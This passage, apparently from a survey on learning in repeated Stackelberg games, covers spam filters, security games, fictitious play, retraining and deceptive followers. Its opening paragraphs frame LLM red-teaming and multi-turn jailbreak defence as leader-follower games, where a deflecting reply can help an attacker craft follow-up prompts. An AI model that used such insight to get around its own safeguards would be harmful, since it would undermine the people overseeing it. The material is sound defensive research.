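In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) describe red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's weaknesses, as a game in which providers move first by deploying a model and users then find harmful uses for it. They cite Shivadekar's *Red Teaming LLMs: A Stackelberg Game Approach to AI Safety* (2025) and the Self-RedTeam paper as examples. Self-RedTeam does not fit this description well, because it looks for a Nash equilibrium and has the attacker move first in each exchange.

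*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models the defender as the leader within a conversation. The defender commits to a response, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. The possible conversations form a tree whose branches end in a safe interaction, a blocked user or a successful attack, and the defender chooses each response with the attacker's later moves in mind. Looking ahead matters when the defender answers a dangerous request by steering towards a safer topic. That response is harmless when judged on its own, but it may help the attacker write a better follow-up, and a defender that learns only from the score of each separate response would miss this risk.

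The leader can also decide how to oversee a model. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), a defender has too few resources to protect every target and chooses at random which ones to cover. The attacker observes the probabilities and picks one target. This is the same kind of commitment as the filter's choice between scanning text and images.

Danskin's theorem suggests a way to train with the provider as leader. The developer would train the attacker until it has nearly its best response to the current defender, take one small defender step, and repeat. In a zero-sum game, each defender step approximately lowers the loss that the defender would suffer after release. Wen and colleagues' procedure would come close to this if each round had many attacker steps and very few defender steps. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues compare their schedule with one of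 this kind.

The zero-sum assumption is doubtful here too. In both training games, the attacker's reward goes up if the defender refuses a benign request, but no real attacker wants such a refusal. Ordinary users want their benign requests answered, and they don't phrase them to look as dangerous as possible. Training on benign requests phrased to look dangerous is a sensible precaution against a defender that refuses too much, but it also prepares the defender for people who hardly exist, just as the worst-case spam filter was prepared for senders who sabotage their own messages.

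## Using memory, smaller steps and look-ahead

In last-move play, a player ignores every move but the latest, moves all the way to its best response, and doesn't consider how the opponent will answer. Changing any one of these three things can make play settle where it would otherwise cycle or diverge, but the changes don't all lead to the same point.

### Averaging past attacks

In the quadratic spam game with $b=2$, retraining on the latest attack diverges, although the game has an equilibrium at $w=0.2$. If the learner instead trains equally on all past attacks, while the spammer still responds only to the current filter, each new weight is 1 minus four times the average of all earlier weights.

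| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the latest attack** | 1 | −3 | 13 | −51 | 205 | −819 |
| **Trained on all attacks so far** | 1 | −3 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 0.2 |

With memory, play reaches the equilibrium in round 5 and stays there. It reaches the equilibrium exactly only because of the particular numbers used here, but the average converges in this game for any $b$, because each new attack shifts it less than the one before.

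George Brown proposed a version, now called fictitious play, in which both players do this. Each player best-responds to a mixture of the opponent's past moves, weighted by how often each occurred. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play solves two-player zero-sum games.

In the example of the filter that scans either text or images, suppose an advertisement is worth the same in either place, and both players start with text and choose text whenever they are indifferent. The spammer then uses text once, images 5 times, text 9 times, images 13 times and text 17 times. At the end of these runs, text's share of all advertisements so far is 100%, 17%, 67%, 36% and 60%. The share approaches the equilibrium value of one half, but the moves never settle, and the runs keep getting longer.

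A developer who simulates this game should release a filter that chooses at random what to scan, using the proportions from the simulation, rather than one that repeats the last move. Memory alone doesn't protect a learner that always scans whichever part held more advertisements in the past, because a spammer who can see that choice will use the other part every time.

Convergence can also be very slow. If the players have $m$ and $n$ moves, the classical analysis bounds the error after $t$ rounds by a multiple of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten moves each, halving this bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, which would require only four times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) refutes this with a ten-by-ten game in which the error falls no faster than $t^{-1/3}$,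 even though no ties occur after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the rate can be as slow as $t^{-c}$ for arbitrarily small $c > 0$. These games are specially constructed, so we can't infer from them how long a typical game takes.

If a game has many equilibria, the proportions may also drift among them forever. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples in which this happens under every tie-breaking rule. The drift does the learner little harm, since the learner's loss is the same at every equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

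Fictitious play converges in some classes of non-zero-sum games, including potential games and, with suitable tie-breaking, games where each player has two moves. It therefore converges to the Nash equilibrium when text earns the spammer 4 and images earn 2, although the learner would lose less by committing to its probabilities.

### No-regret learning

A player's regret is the difference between its average result and what its best single move would have earned over the same rounds. A no-regret method drives this difference to zero (or below) whatever the opponent does. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study the best-known family, follow the regularized leader. The player adds up what each move would have earned so far, collects the totals in a vector $y$, and chooses probabilities $x$ that maximise

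$$y\cdot x-h(x).$$

The penalty $h$ favours spreading the probabilities out. Without it, the rule is fictitious play.

In a zero-sum game, low regret on both sides brings the averages close to equilibrium. Let $\bar w$ and $\bar a$ be the players' average mixtures, and suppose neither player's regret exceeds $r$. The learner's average loss is then at most $\min_w L(w,\bar a)+r$ and at least $\max_a L(\bar w,a)-r$, so

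$$\max_a L(\bar w,a)\;\le\;\min_w L(w,\bar a)+2r.$$

Neither player can gain more than $2r$ by deviating from the averages. The argument also works for models with numerical weights if $L$ is convex in $w$ and concave in $a$. For a neural network, $L$ is not convex in $w$, so averaging the weights may produce a bad model, and the developer would have to pick one of the past networks at random for each message.

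Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the moves themselves can still cycle. They study the rule in continuous time, where regret falls as fast as $1/t$, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for the usual version in rounds. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its start. We can see why in the scanning game. Let $p$ be the probability that the filter scans text and $q$ the probability that the advertisement is in text. Under the most common choice of $h$, the product

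$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. If play starts at $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, the product is 0.04, while at the equilibrium it is 0.0625, so play can't get there. Instead, $p$ swings between 0.8 and 0.2 forever and averages one half.

In zero-sum games, this kind of play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium that involves no randomising. Most large games don't meet this condition.

The method's main attraction is that a player needs to know only its own payoffs. The guarantee is much weaker when the game isn't zero-sum, because low regret then only brings average play to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over pairs of moves where neither player would gain by always playing one fixed move instead. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that such a distribution can consist entirely of moves that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent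 does.

### Keeping every attack in the training set

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned the common practice of retraining into an algorithm called RAD. RAD trains a classifier, computes the attacker's best disguise for each malicious item, and adds every new disguise to the training data, keeping the original items. It then retrains on all the data and repeats these steps until no new disguise appears. It must eventually stop if the number of possible disguises is finite.

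Let $\hat w$ be the final model. Its training data contain the attacker's response to $\hat w$ itself, since otherwise the program would have continued. The training loss therefore includes everything the learner would lose after that response, plus the losses on older disguises. Writing $a(w)$ for the response to $w$, we get

$$\min_w L(w,a(w))\;\le\;L(\hat w,a(\hat w))\;\le\;L_{\text{train}}(\hat w).$$

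The left side is the loss of the best commitment. Li and colleagues correctly describe this as minimising an upper bound on that loss, but their description doesn't establish how close the bound is. A low training loss guarantees that the final model is good against the modelled attacker, but a high one may mean only that the program counted each item many times, once for each disguise.

In the scanning game, for instance, the program collects one advertisement in text and one in an image, and the filter misses one of them whichever part it scans. The resulting bound, that the attacker may always win, is correct. Fictitious play on the same record would have found the random filter that loses half the time.

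Keeping old attacks can't create a stable point either. In the one-point squared-loss game with $\kappa=2$, the weight diverges when the model is retrained on the latest attack. Training on all the data gives weights of 1, 1.15, 1.26, 1.33 and 1.40, the last of which is close to the best commitment of 1.41. The weight then grows past this value without limit, though more slowly than with retraining on the latest attack, and the program never stops because each response is new.

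Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that the guarantee also fails if the developer drops old attacks or reweights them to restore the original balance of malicious and benign items. It requires the program to find the attacker's best disguise, a problem that is often NP-hard. They instead use a search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from random points. The bound then holds with high probability, with an allowance for cases where the search fails.

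In experiments by Li and colleagues, RAD usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron email reduced to 30 yes-or-no features, it did nearly as well as SMA, a method that searches for the best commitment directly. SMA can handle only about 10 to 30 features, while RAD also ran on 2,000. Ordinary classifiers failed when the attacker faced little penalty for changing data, but retrained classifiers did about equally well at every penalty level. On unaltered data, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones.

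In most of these tests, the simulated attacker was the same in training and testing. The method also worked when the learner assumed the wrong formula for the attacker's penalty. Another test used emails that people had altered to get past a filter. These people were much less effective than the simulated attackers, and training on a model of their behaviour helped, but the test included only 10 malicious emails.

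Like RAD, SMA keeps a list of past disguises, but it doesn't have to fit all of them at once. It finds the best model on the assumption that each attacker will respond with whichever listed disguise works best against that model, which makes it a Stackelberg method. It then adds the attackers' new best disguises to the list and solves the problem again. To keep the problem manageable, Li and Vorobeychik group the malicious items into 100 clusters and often compute attacks approximately, so in practice SMA solves a simplified game.

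*Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies iterative retraining to malicious PDF files. An evasion is useful only if the altered file still causes the intended harm, so a program that changes features freely may fill the training data with attacks that nobody could carry out.

### Solving a growing game

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003. It keeps a list of moves for each player and solves the game restricted to those lists, allowing each player to randomise. It then searches all possible moves for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds any that do better to the lists, and repeats. When neither search finds an improvement, the current mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

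Suppose both players' lists in the scanning game start with text alone. The spammer's best response is images, so it adds images to its list. In the enlarged game the spammer always uses images, so the learner adds scanning images. In the next solution, both players choose between text and images with equal probability, and the algorithm stops. Last-move play goes through the same moves but cycles forever, because the players respond to single moves and never to the mixture.

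In a finite game the algorithm always stops. It often needs only a small share of the moves, but in the worst case it lists all of them. Each round requires an exact best response from both players. Solving the restricted game is easy if the game is zero-sum but can be hard otherwise.

### How much old data helps

In performative prediction, where the data change in response to the model, a learner can also train on data from earlier deployments. Khorsandi and colleagues show that training on any mixture of these past data sets has the same stable points as ordinary retraining. The choice of mixture affects whether play reaches those points and how fast.

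Whether averaging past rounds helps depends on the direction of the feedback. In the quadratic game, where the spammer's response pushes the learner back, last-move play converges if $k=b^2/(pq)$ is below 1. Training on the average of the last $n$ rounds converges if $k<n$, so for $b=2$ five rounds are enough. If the data instead reinforce the learner's last move, averaging doesn't raise the limit on $k$. For example, if each retraining pushes a learner 10% further from the stable point, it will keep moving away however many past rounds it averages.

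Khorsandi and colleagues give a general result for averaging two rounds, which moves the limit on their measure of feedback from 1 to about 1.155. Their argument is that successive models get closer together below the new limit, but this isn't always true. Let the outcome be 1 or −1 with a mean of 1.1 times the prediction, and let the learner use squared loss and keep its predictions within 0.01 of zero. The feedback on their measure is then about 1.11. Near zero, the gap between successive models eventually grows by about 7% per round, until the prediction reaches its limit. (Play does end at a stable point, but only because the limit stops it.)

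They also prove that memory can't help much in the worst case. In the setting of Perdomo and colleagues, on some problems no mixture of past data can multiply the distance to the stable point by less than $\varepsilon\beta/(2\gamma)$ per round, which is half the factor for ordinary retraining.

In their credit-scoring simulation, rejected applicants draw new values for the features they can change. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after applicants responded, and longer memories brought smaller gains. A smaller change means that the models were closer to a stable point, but it doesn't mean that their loss was lower. Keeping more rounds also takes more time and storage.

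### Moving part of the way

A learner can instead use only the latest attack but move a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best response. In the quadratic game with $b=2$, the best response to the current attack is $1-4w_t$, so

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,w_t+\eta\,(1-4w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}-0.2=(1-5\eta)(w_t-0.2).$$

Play converges if $\eta$ is below 0.4. With $\eta=0.2$, it goes from 1 to 0.2 in one step. In general, $\eta$ has to be below $2/(1+k)$, and $1/(1+k)$ is the best choice.

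Fictitious play is closely related. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes it as an optimisation method with a step of $1/(t+1)$, because each new move shifts the average by that fraction. In the memory example above, the average weight moved 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and then 1/5 of the way to the best response, and the last step brought it to exactly 0.2.

A developer can shorten the step by adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$ for moving away from the current model. In the quadratic game this gives $\eta=p/(p+\lambda)$, so $\lambda=4$ produces the ideal step for $b=2$. The penalty vanishes once the model stops changing, so the equilibrium stays at 0.2, whereas a penalty on the weights themselves would move it.

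Shorter steps don't help when the feedback reinforces the learner's moves. If a full retraining multiplies the error by 1.1, a step one tenth as long multiplies it by 1.01, so the error still grows, but more slowly. So it isn't surprising that Khorsandi and colleagues found no better worst-case rate with the penalty than without it.

Small steps may fail to reach the equilibrium if the players' costs have no curvature, even against an opponent that pushes back. For example, if the learner's cost is $wa$, the attacker's is $-wa$, and both follow their gradients with step size $s$, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Play therefore spirals outwards, however small $s$ is. In the limit of infinitely small steps, play circles the equilibrium, as it does for the no-regret players in the scanning game.

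### Looking ahead to the reply

Memory and damping change how play reaches a Nash equilibrium of the spam game, but they don't change where that equilibrium is. To find the best commitment, the learner has to follow the full slope of its cost, including the term for the attacker's response, $(\partial L/\partial a)\,a'(w)$. Retraining leaves this term out.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff published a method for this in 2020. They obtain $a'(w)$ without solving the attacker's problem again for every nearby $w$. At the attacker's best response, $\partial A/\partial a=0$, and this must stay true as $w$ changes. Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives

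$$a'(w)=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2A}{\partial a^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2A}{\partial a\,\partial w}.$$

In the spam game with $b=0.5$, the attacker's cost is $\frac12a^2-0.5wa$, so $a'(w)=0.5$. The full slope of the learner's cost is $1.5w-1$. A learner that starts at 0.8, where ordinary retraining settles, and subtracts half the slope at each step moves to 0.7, 0.675 and 0.669, approaching the best commitment of 2/3.

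With more complicated cost functions, the method may reach only a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where no small change in the commitment helps the learner. Fiez and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games the exact version of their method converges only to such points. The substituted objective of Balcan and colleagues also accounts for the attacker's response, but it requires an explicit formula for the attack. The method of Fiez and colleagues requires only second derivatives of the attacker's cost function, though the learner has to know that function. Using these derivatives takes a lot of computation for a neural network with many parameters.

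The method can fail when the best response jumps. In the scanning game where text earns 4 and images earn 2, the spammer uses text when the learner scans it less than two thirds of the time, and images when the learner scans text more often than that. The spammer's response has slope zero everywhere except at the jump. Below two thirds, the learner's loss falls as it scans text more often, so it keeps increasing its scanning until it crosses the threshold. The spammer then switches to images and the learner moves back. With small equal steps, the learner's loss alternates between about 1/3 and 2/3, for an average of 1/2. This is no better than its loss at the Nash equilibrium, whereas the best commitment, just below the threshold, gives a loss of about 1/3.

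If both players look ahead in this way, each wrongly treats the other as a follower. The spam game then settles at $w=0.69$ and $a=0.28$, which is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a Stackelberg equilibrium with either leader. The learner's cost there is −0.357, lower than at any of those equilibria.

### Update speed and order of play

In a zero-sum game, as Danskin's theorem suggests, the learner can get much of the benefit of look-ahead by moving slowly while the attacker moves fast. In 2020, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan showed that as the attacker's speed advantage grows, the stable resting points of this two-speed gradient descent-ascent become local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. A local minimax point is a local best commitment.

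Such a point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Let

$$L(w,a)=-\tfrac12w^2+2wa-\tfrac12a^2.$$

The attacker's best response is $a=2w$, which leaves the learner with a loss of $1.5w^2$, so the best commitment is $w=0$. But if the attacker stayed at $a=0$, the learner would want to move as far from zero as possible. Suppose the players follow their gradients with very small steps, and the attacker moves $\tau$ times as fast as the learner. Play converges to zero if $\tau>1$, circles if $\tau=1$ and spirals away if $\tau<1$. Slowing both players by the same factor therefore wouldn't help.

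When the game isn't zero-sum, the slower player becomes the leader, as in the result of Zrnic and colleagues, only if it also waits for the other's response. In the spam game with $b=0.5$, a provider that follows only its ordinary gradient stops at the Nash equilibrium weight of 0.8, however fast the spammer adapts. Suppose a provider at 0.8 tries a weight of 0.7. Its cost first rises from −0.320 to −0.315, because the spammer is still using the old effort of 0.4. Once the spammer lowers its effort to 0.35, the cost falls to −0.3325. The provider would therefore keep the change only if it waited for the spammer to adapt before judging it.

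### Which equilibrium each method reaches

| Method | Where it can settle | What the learner must know in live play |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious play, no-regret learning** | Nash, for the averages, in zero-sum games and some others | Its own payoffs and past attacks |
| **RAD** | Neither in general, though a low training loss guarantees a good model | Its own payoffs and the attacker's response to each model |
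| **Double oracle** | Nash, usually with randomisation | Both players' payoffs |
| **Partial steps** | Nash, if the feedback isn't too reinforcing | Its own payoffs and the latest attack |
| **Two-speed gradients** | Local Stackelberg in zero-sum games, usually Nash candidates in others | Its own payoffs and the latest attack |
| **SMA, gradients through the response** | Stackelberg, often only approximate or local | Both players' payoffs |

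## Learning the best commitment from an opponent's reactions

"Repeated Stackelberg game" can also mean a game in which the learner commits to a filter in every round, and the attacker sees it and responds. The learner starts without knowing the attacker's payoffs, so it can't compute the best commitment in advance. It has to work it out by using each attack as evidence of how the attacker responds to a given filter, whereas a learner that simply retrains treats the last attack as fixed.

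In the game where a filter scans either text or images, and text earns the spammer 4 and images 2, the learner's best commitment is to scan text just under two thirds of the time. A learner that doesn't know the earnings can find this threshold by trial. It scans text half the time, and the spammer uses text. It then tries 75%, and the spammer switches to images, so the threshold lies somewhere between. If the learner keeps halving the interval, ten rounds locate the threshold to within 0.001. The learner finds out only that text is worth twice as much as images, which is enough to choose the best commitment.

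### Mapping the responses

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) extended this kind of search to games with any finite number of moves. A commitment is a list of $d$ probabilities, one for each of the leader's moves. The follower's expected payoff from each of its $k$ responses is linear in these probabilities, so the commitments that make two responses equally good lie on a flat surface. These surfaces divide the commitments into at most $k$ convex regions, each with its own best response. Once the leader knows the regions, it can use linear programming to find the best commitment in each, then choose the best of these.

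The algorithm finds the regions as follows:

1. Try random commitments until every response with a reasonably large region has turned up.
2. For each response, keep an outer estimate of its region, which at first contains every commitment.
3. If two estimates overlap, try a commitment in the overlap. The follower's response there must differ from at least one of the two. Draw a line from this commitment to a known point in that response's region, and find a boundary on the line by repeated halving.
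4. Find $d$ points on the same boundary, which determine the whole surface, and trim the estimates accordingly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no two estimates overlap.

Searching the line between two known points with different responses would be simpler, but it can miss the boundary the leader is looking for because a third region may lie between the points.

The number of rounds grows as

$$Fk\log k+dk^2L,$$

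where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the solution and $1/F$ is the share of all commitments that the smallest relevant region takes up. The first term comes from the random trials and can be enormous if some region is tiny. Letchford and colleagues ignore regions below a chosen size, partly because a solution inside one would be unstable anyway.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that $F$ can grow exponentially with $L$ even if the leader has only two moves. It replaces the random trials with a search of the corners of each outer estimate. If the follower responds the same way at every corner, convexity guarantees the same response throughout the estimate. Otherwise, the leader has found a new response. This search takes a manageable number of rounds whenever one of the players has a small, fixed number of moves.

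When both players have many moves, every method needs exponentially many tests in the worst case. Peng and colleagues prove this with a game in which one of the follower's responses is best only near a single corner out of a huge number, and the leader's payoff depends heavily on finding that corner. When the leader has 20 moves, there are 184,756 possible corners, and testing one gives no information about the others.

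### Security games need fewer trials

In a security game, a defender spreads limited protection over $n$ targets and the attacker chooses one to attack. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used algorithms that compute such commitments. The scanning game is a security game with two targets, text and images.

Learning is easier here because the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well the defender protects that target. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gave a method that needs only polynomially many rounds. Peng and colleagues reduced the growth from about $n^{6.5}L$ to $n^3L$. To check the region of a target $i$, their defender protects $i$ as heavily as the estimated region allows and gives no protection to targets that the attacker has not yet chosen. If the attacker still chooses $i$, none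 of those other targets can be the best response anywhere in the region, so a single trial replaces the search through all the corners.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, reduced the growth to roughly $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. They show that among commitments that waste no protection on targets the attacker would ignore, the best one for the defender also gives the attacker the lowest payoff. In the scanning game, for example, the spammer earns the least, 4/3, at the threshold of two thirds. The attacker's best payoff is much easier to minimise than the defender's loss because it changes continuously, while the defender's loss jumps at such thresholds. The search is simple because the defender learns from each attack that the best commitment protects the attacked target at least as much as the current one does.

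### Attackers who change from round to round

All these searches assume that every response reflects the same payoffs. But a provider's filter faces many spammers, and the learner may not know which kind comes next. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) let an adversary choose the sequence of attackers from $k$ known types. Each attacker sees the current commitment and best-responds to it.

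They measure the learner's regret against the best fixed commitment, given how the same attackers would have responded to it. Ordinary regret holds the attacks fixed, which can hide a large loss. At the Nash equilibrium of the scanning game, half the advertisements are in text, and the learner loses 1/2 on average. The learner would also have lost 1/2 against those advertisements by always scanning text, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have lost only 1/3 with the best commitment, because the spammer would have responded differently.

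The learner needs to consider only a finite list of commitments. Suppose some spammers, unlike the usual ones, earn 4 from images and 2 from text. They switch from text to images once the filter scans text more than a third of the time. Between 1/3 and 2/3, no spammer changes its response, so the learner's total loss is linear in how often the filter scans text and is lowest at one end. In larger games, the commitments also divide into regions where no opponent changes its response, and the learner can run a no-regret method on only the corners of those regions (or points just inside them).

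If the learner finds out the attacker's type after each round, the bound on its total regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt T$. If it sees only which target the attacker chose, it must use some rounds for experiments to estimate how common each type is, and the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. To halve the bound on average regret, the learner needs four times as many rounds when it learns the types and eight times as many when it doesn't.

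The list of types is essential. Balcan, Blum and colleagues describe a game in which each new attacker punishes the learner unless the learner's commitment lies in one half of the previous safe interval. The adversary chooses the half at random, so the learner guesses wrong half the time and loses $T/2$ on average. Yet in hindsight, some commitment always lies inside all the chosen intervals and would have lost nothing. The construction needs almost $2^{T+1}$ types, far more than real spammers are likely to show, but it rules out any guarantee that covers all possible attackers.

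In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow several attackers at once and let the number of targets each can hit change over time. Their learner achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ even if it sees only the combined outcome of each round. The payoffs of all commitments depend on the same few unknown numbers, so the learner can try a small set of commitments and estimate the payoffs of the others. They also prove that no method can improve on the $\sqrt T$ order in this setting. The learner must know the payoffs of every attacker type. The mix of attackers may depend on earlier rounds, but each attacker best-responds to the current commitment without planning ahead.

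A learner can sometimes predict the attacker's type from context, such as motion-sensor data in a wildlife park. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris study games in which an unknown rule determines the type from the context. If contexts and types can be arbitrary, regret may grow in proportion to $T$. They therefore assume that the rule belongs to a class the learner knows, and define a measure of that class's complexity that determines the best achievable regret.

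Their measure differs from the usual one for classification because mistaking one type for another matters only if it leads to a bad commitment, so a learner may do well even when it can't learn to predict types accurately. For example, if two kinds of spammer switch from text to images at almost the same threshold, the learner can scan text slightly less often than the lower threshold. This is nearly the best commitment against both kinds, so the learner doesn't have to tell them apart. The follower has no memory in this model either, and the learner finds out the follower's type after the round.

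### Attackers who mislead the learner

A spammer who will face the same leader in later rounds has a reason to respond dishonestly. Letchford and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the follower is new each round or cares only about the current one. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) studies a follower who responds as if its payoffs were different, so that the leader settles on a commitment that suits the follower.

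In the scanning game, the spammer can behave as if images earned 3.84 instead of 2, which moves the apparent threshold from 0.667 to 0.51. A spammer who pretends and one who doesn't respond the same way when the learner scans text 50% and then 75% of the time.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scanning of text, honest spammer** | 62.5% | 68.8% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| **Honest spammer's earnings** | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
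| **Scanning of text, dishonest spammer** | 62.5% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| **Dishonest spammer's earnings** | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.97 |

The spammer loses about 1.1 over four rounds by deceiving the learner, then gains about 0.6 in every round after that. The learner ends up losing about 0.49 per message instead of 0.33. Pretending that images are worth more than text would backfire, because the learner would then prefer a commitment that pushes the spammer toward images.

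The remedy of Haghtalab and colleagues is to react more slowly. They assume that the follower discounts the future, so that a payoff $t$ rounds away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one today. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner ignores each response for $D$ rounds, deceiving it can gain the follower at most

$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a long enough delay, the follower won't sacrifice more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ to mislead the learner. A delay of $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ rounds, rounded up, is enough. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 47 rounds if $\gamma=0.9$ and 691 if $\gamma=0.99$, so the delay is much longer for a more patient follower.

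An attacker can still tell small lies near a threshold, where its options earn almost the same. In the scanning game, a spammer unwilling to give up more than 0.1 of its earnings in a round can mislead the learner only when the scanning probability is within 0.017 of two thirds. The learner therefore needs a search that tolerates wrong answers near thresholds. Some methods fail under such errors, but Haghtalab and colleagues designed one for security games that tolerates them.

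A learner can add a delay to any method by running $D$ copies of it in turn, each learning only from its own rounds, but this may multiply the regret by $D$. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues do better by working in batches, which keeps the regret to roughly $n\big(\log T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big)$. Their bound for strategic classification is much weaker. It grows as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds.

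Delay does little harm in these models because the attacker's payoffs don't change, or vary only by chance around a fixed pattern. A real provider that waits 47 rounds before reacting to a new kind of spam is safe from manipulation but lets the new spam through in the meantime.

### Is it wise to answer the last move?

A learner that best-responds to the previous round is easy to predict. Whether this hurts the learner depends on the game. In Liu and Chawla's two-by-two game, such a learner retrains after an attack and leaves the filter alone after a quiet round. A far-sighted attacker has three simple plans:

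| Attacker's plan | Attacker's average payoff | Learner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack every round** | 2 | 2 |
| **Attack every other round** | 2.5 | 2 |
| **Never attack** | 3 | 4 |

The averages leave out the first round, when there is nothing to react to. In the long run, the attacker does best by never attacking. The learner then gets 4, twice its payoff at the Nash equilibrium, because retraining after an attack deters the attacker. But this works only against a single attacker who bears the consequences. If thousands of independent spammers face the same filter, one who holds back gains little, since the others' attacks trigger the retraining anyway.

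The same habit works badly in matching pennies. Suppose an advertisement is worth the same in text and images, the winner of each round gains 1 from the loser, and the learner's filter scans wherever the last advertisement was. A spammer who alternates between text and images then gets through every time, and the learner loses 1 per round. Scanning text or images with equal probability would have kept the learner's expected loss at zero, which is the value of the game.

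The quadratic spam game (with $p=q=c=1$) shows both effects. When the coupling $b$ is 0.5, a far-sighted spammer facing a last-move learner does best to hold its effort at 1/3, as if it had committed first. The learner then does slightly better than it would by committing first. When $b$ is 0.8, the spammer does better by alternating between no effort and an effort of 0.8 than by holding any steady level. After a round with no effort, the learner relies fully on the clue, which the spammer then disguises. This raises the learner's average cost from −0.186 at the equilibrium to −0.078. Two myopic players would have converged to that equilibrium, but their convergence doesn't protect a learner against an opponent who plans ahead.

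### Opponents who remember everything

A longer memory doesn't necessarily help the learner. In the two-by-two game, the learner prefers not to retrain the filter as long as it expects attacks less than half the time. If it responds to the average of all past rounds, the attacker can attack just under half the time without ever causing it to retrain. The attacker then earns nearly 3.5 and the learner about 2.5, compared with 3 and 4 when the learner remembered only the last round.

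The attacker would also get 3.5 from the best randomised commitment. Letchford and colleagues explain the value of commitment with an equivalent game with different names. The leader's payoffs are identical, and the follower gains or loses the same amount by switching its response.

This holds more generally. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* considers opponents that respond approximately to the average of all past play, which includes fictitious play and many common no-regret methods. A player who knows such an opponent's payoffs can earn approximately the value of its best commitment by playing that commitment in every round. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) and others have studied how it can sometimes earn more.

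For example, suppose a provider sets its filter by the share of scams in a sender's past mail. It leaves the filter open up to 10%, applies a basic check from there up to 50%, and applies strict blocking above 50%. A sender with a mixed record then earns the following per message.

| | Open | Basic check | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary mail** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scam** | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The best commitment is to send 10% scams, which earns 3.2 per message. But sending 50 ordinary messages and then 50 scams earns 3.56. The filter responds to the sender's average behaviour, so the sender profits from the scams while the average still reflects its earlier ordinary messages.

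If the first player doesn't know the opponent's payoffs, they are harder to learn when the opponent has a long memory, because the player has to shift its whole average of past play to see the response to a new commitment. Suppose it has used some move half the time so far. Raising that share to 75% takes as many rounds as it has already played, even if it uses the move every time, and returning to 50% takes the same number again. Finding the best commitment overall can therefore take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of the opponent's moves.

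The algorithm in the 2025 paper finds a local Stackelberg equilibrium rather than a global one. It moves the average in small steps and detects changes in the response. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the game but exponentially with the required accuracy, and the paper proves that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. In security games, a local equilibrium is as good for the leader as the global one.

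The learner can exploit an attacker's memory. Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015) considered attackers who respond to past patrols rather than the current one. In the scanning game where text earns 4 and images earn 2, suppose the spammer responds to what the filter did last month. A learner that scans text and images in alternate months then blocks every advertisement. If the spammer responds to the average of the last two months, the learner can again block everything by repeating the cycle images, text, text. Both schedules do better than the best commitment, which loses 1/3 per message.

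Such schedules depend on the attacker sticking to its rule, and a spammer whose messages all fail has good reason to change its rule. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises existing models of human attackers for learning from past attacks without accounting for how attackers adapt after those attacks succeed or fail.
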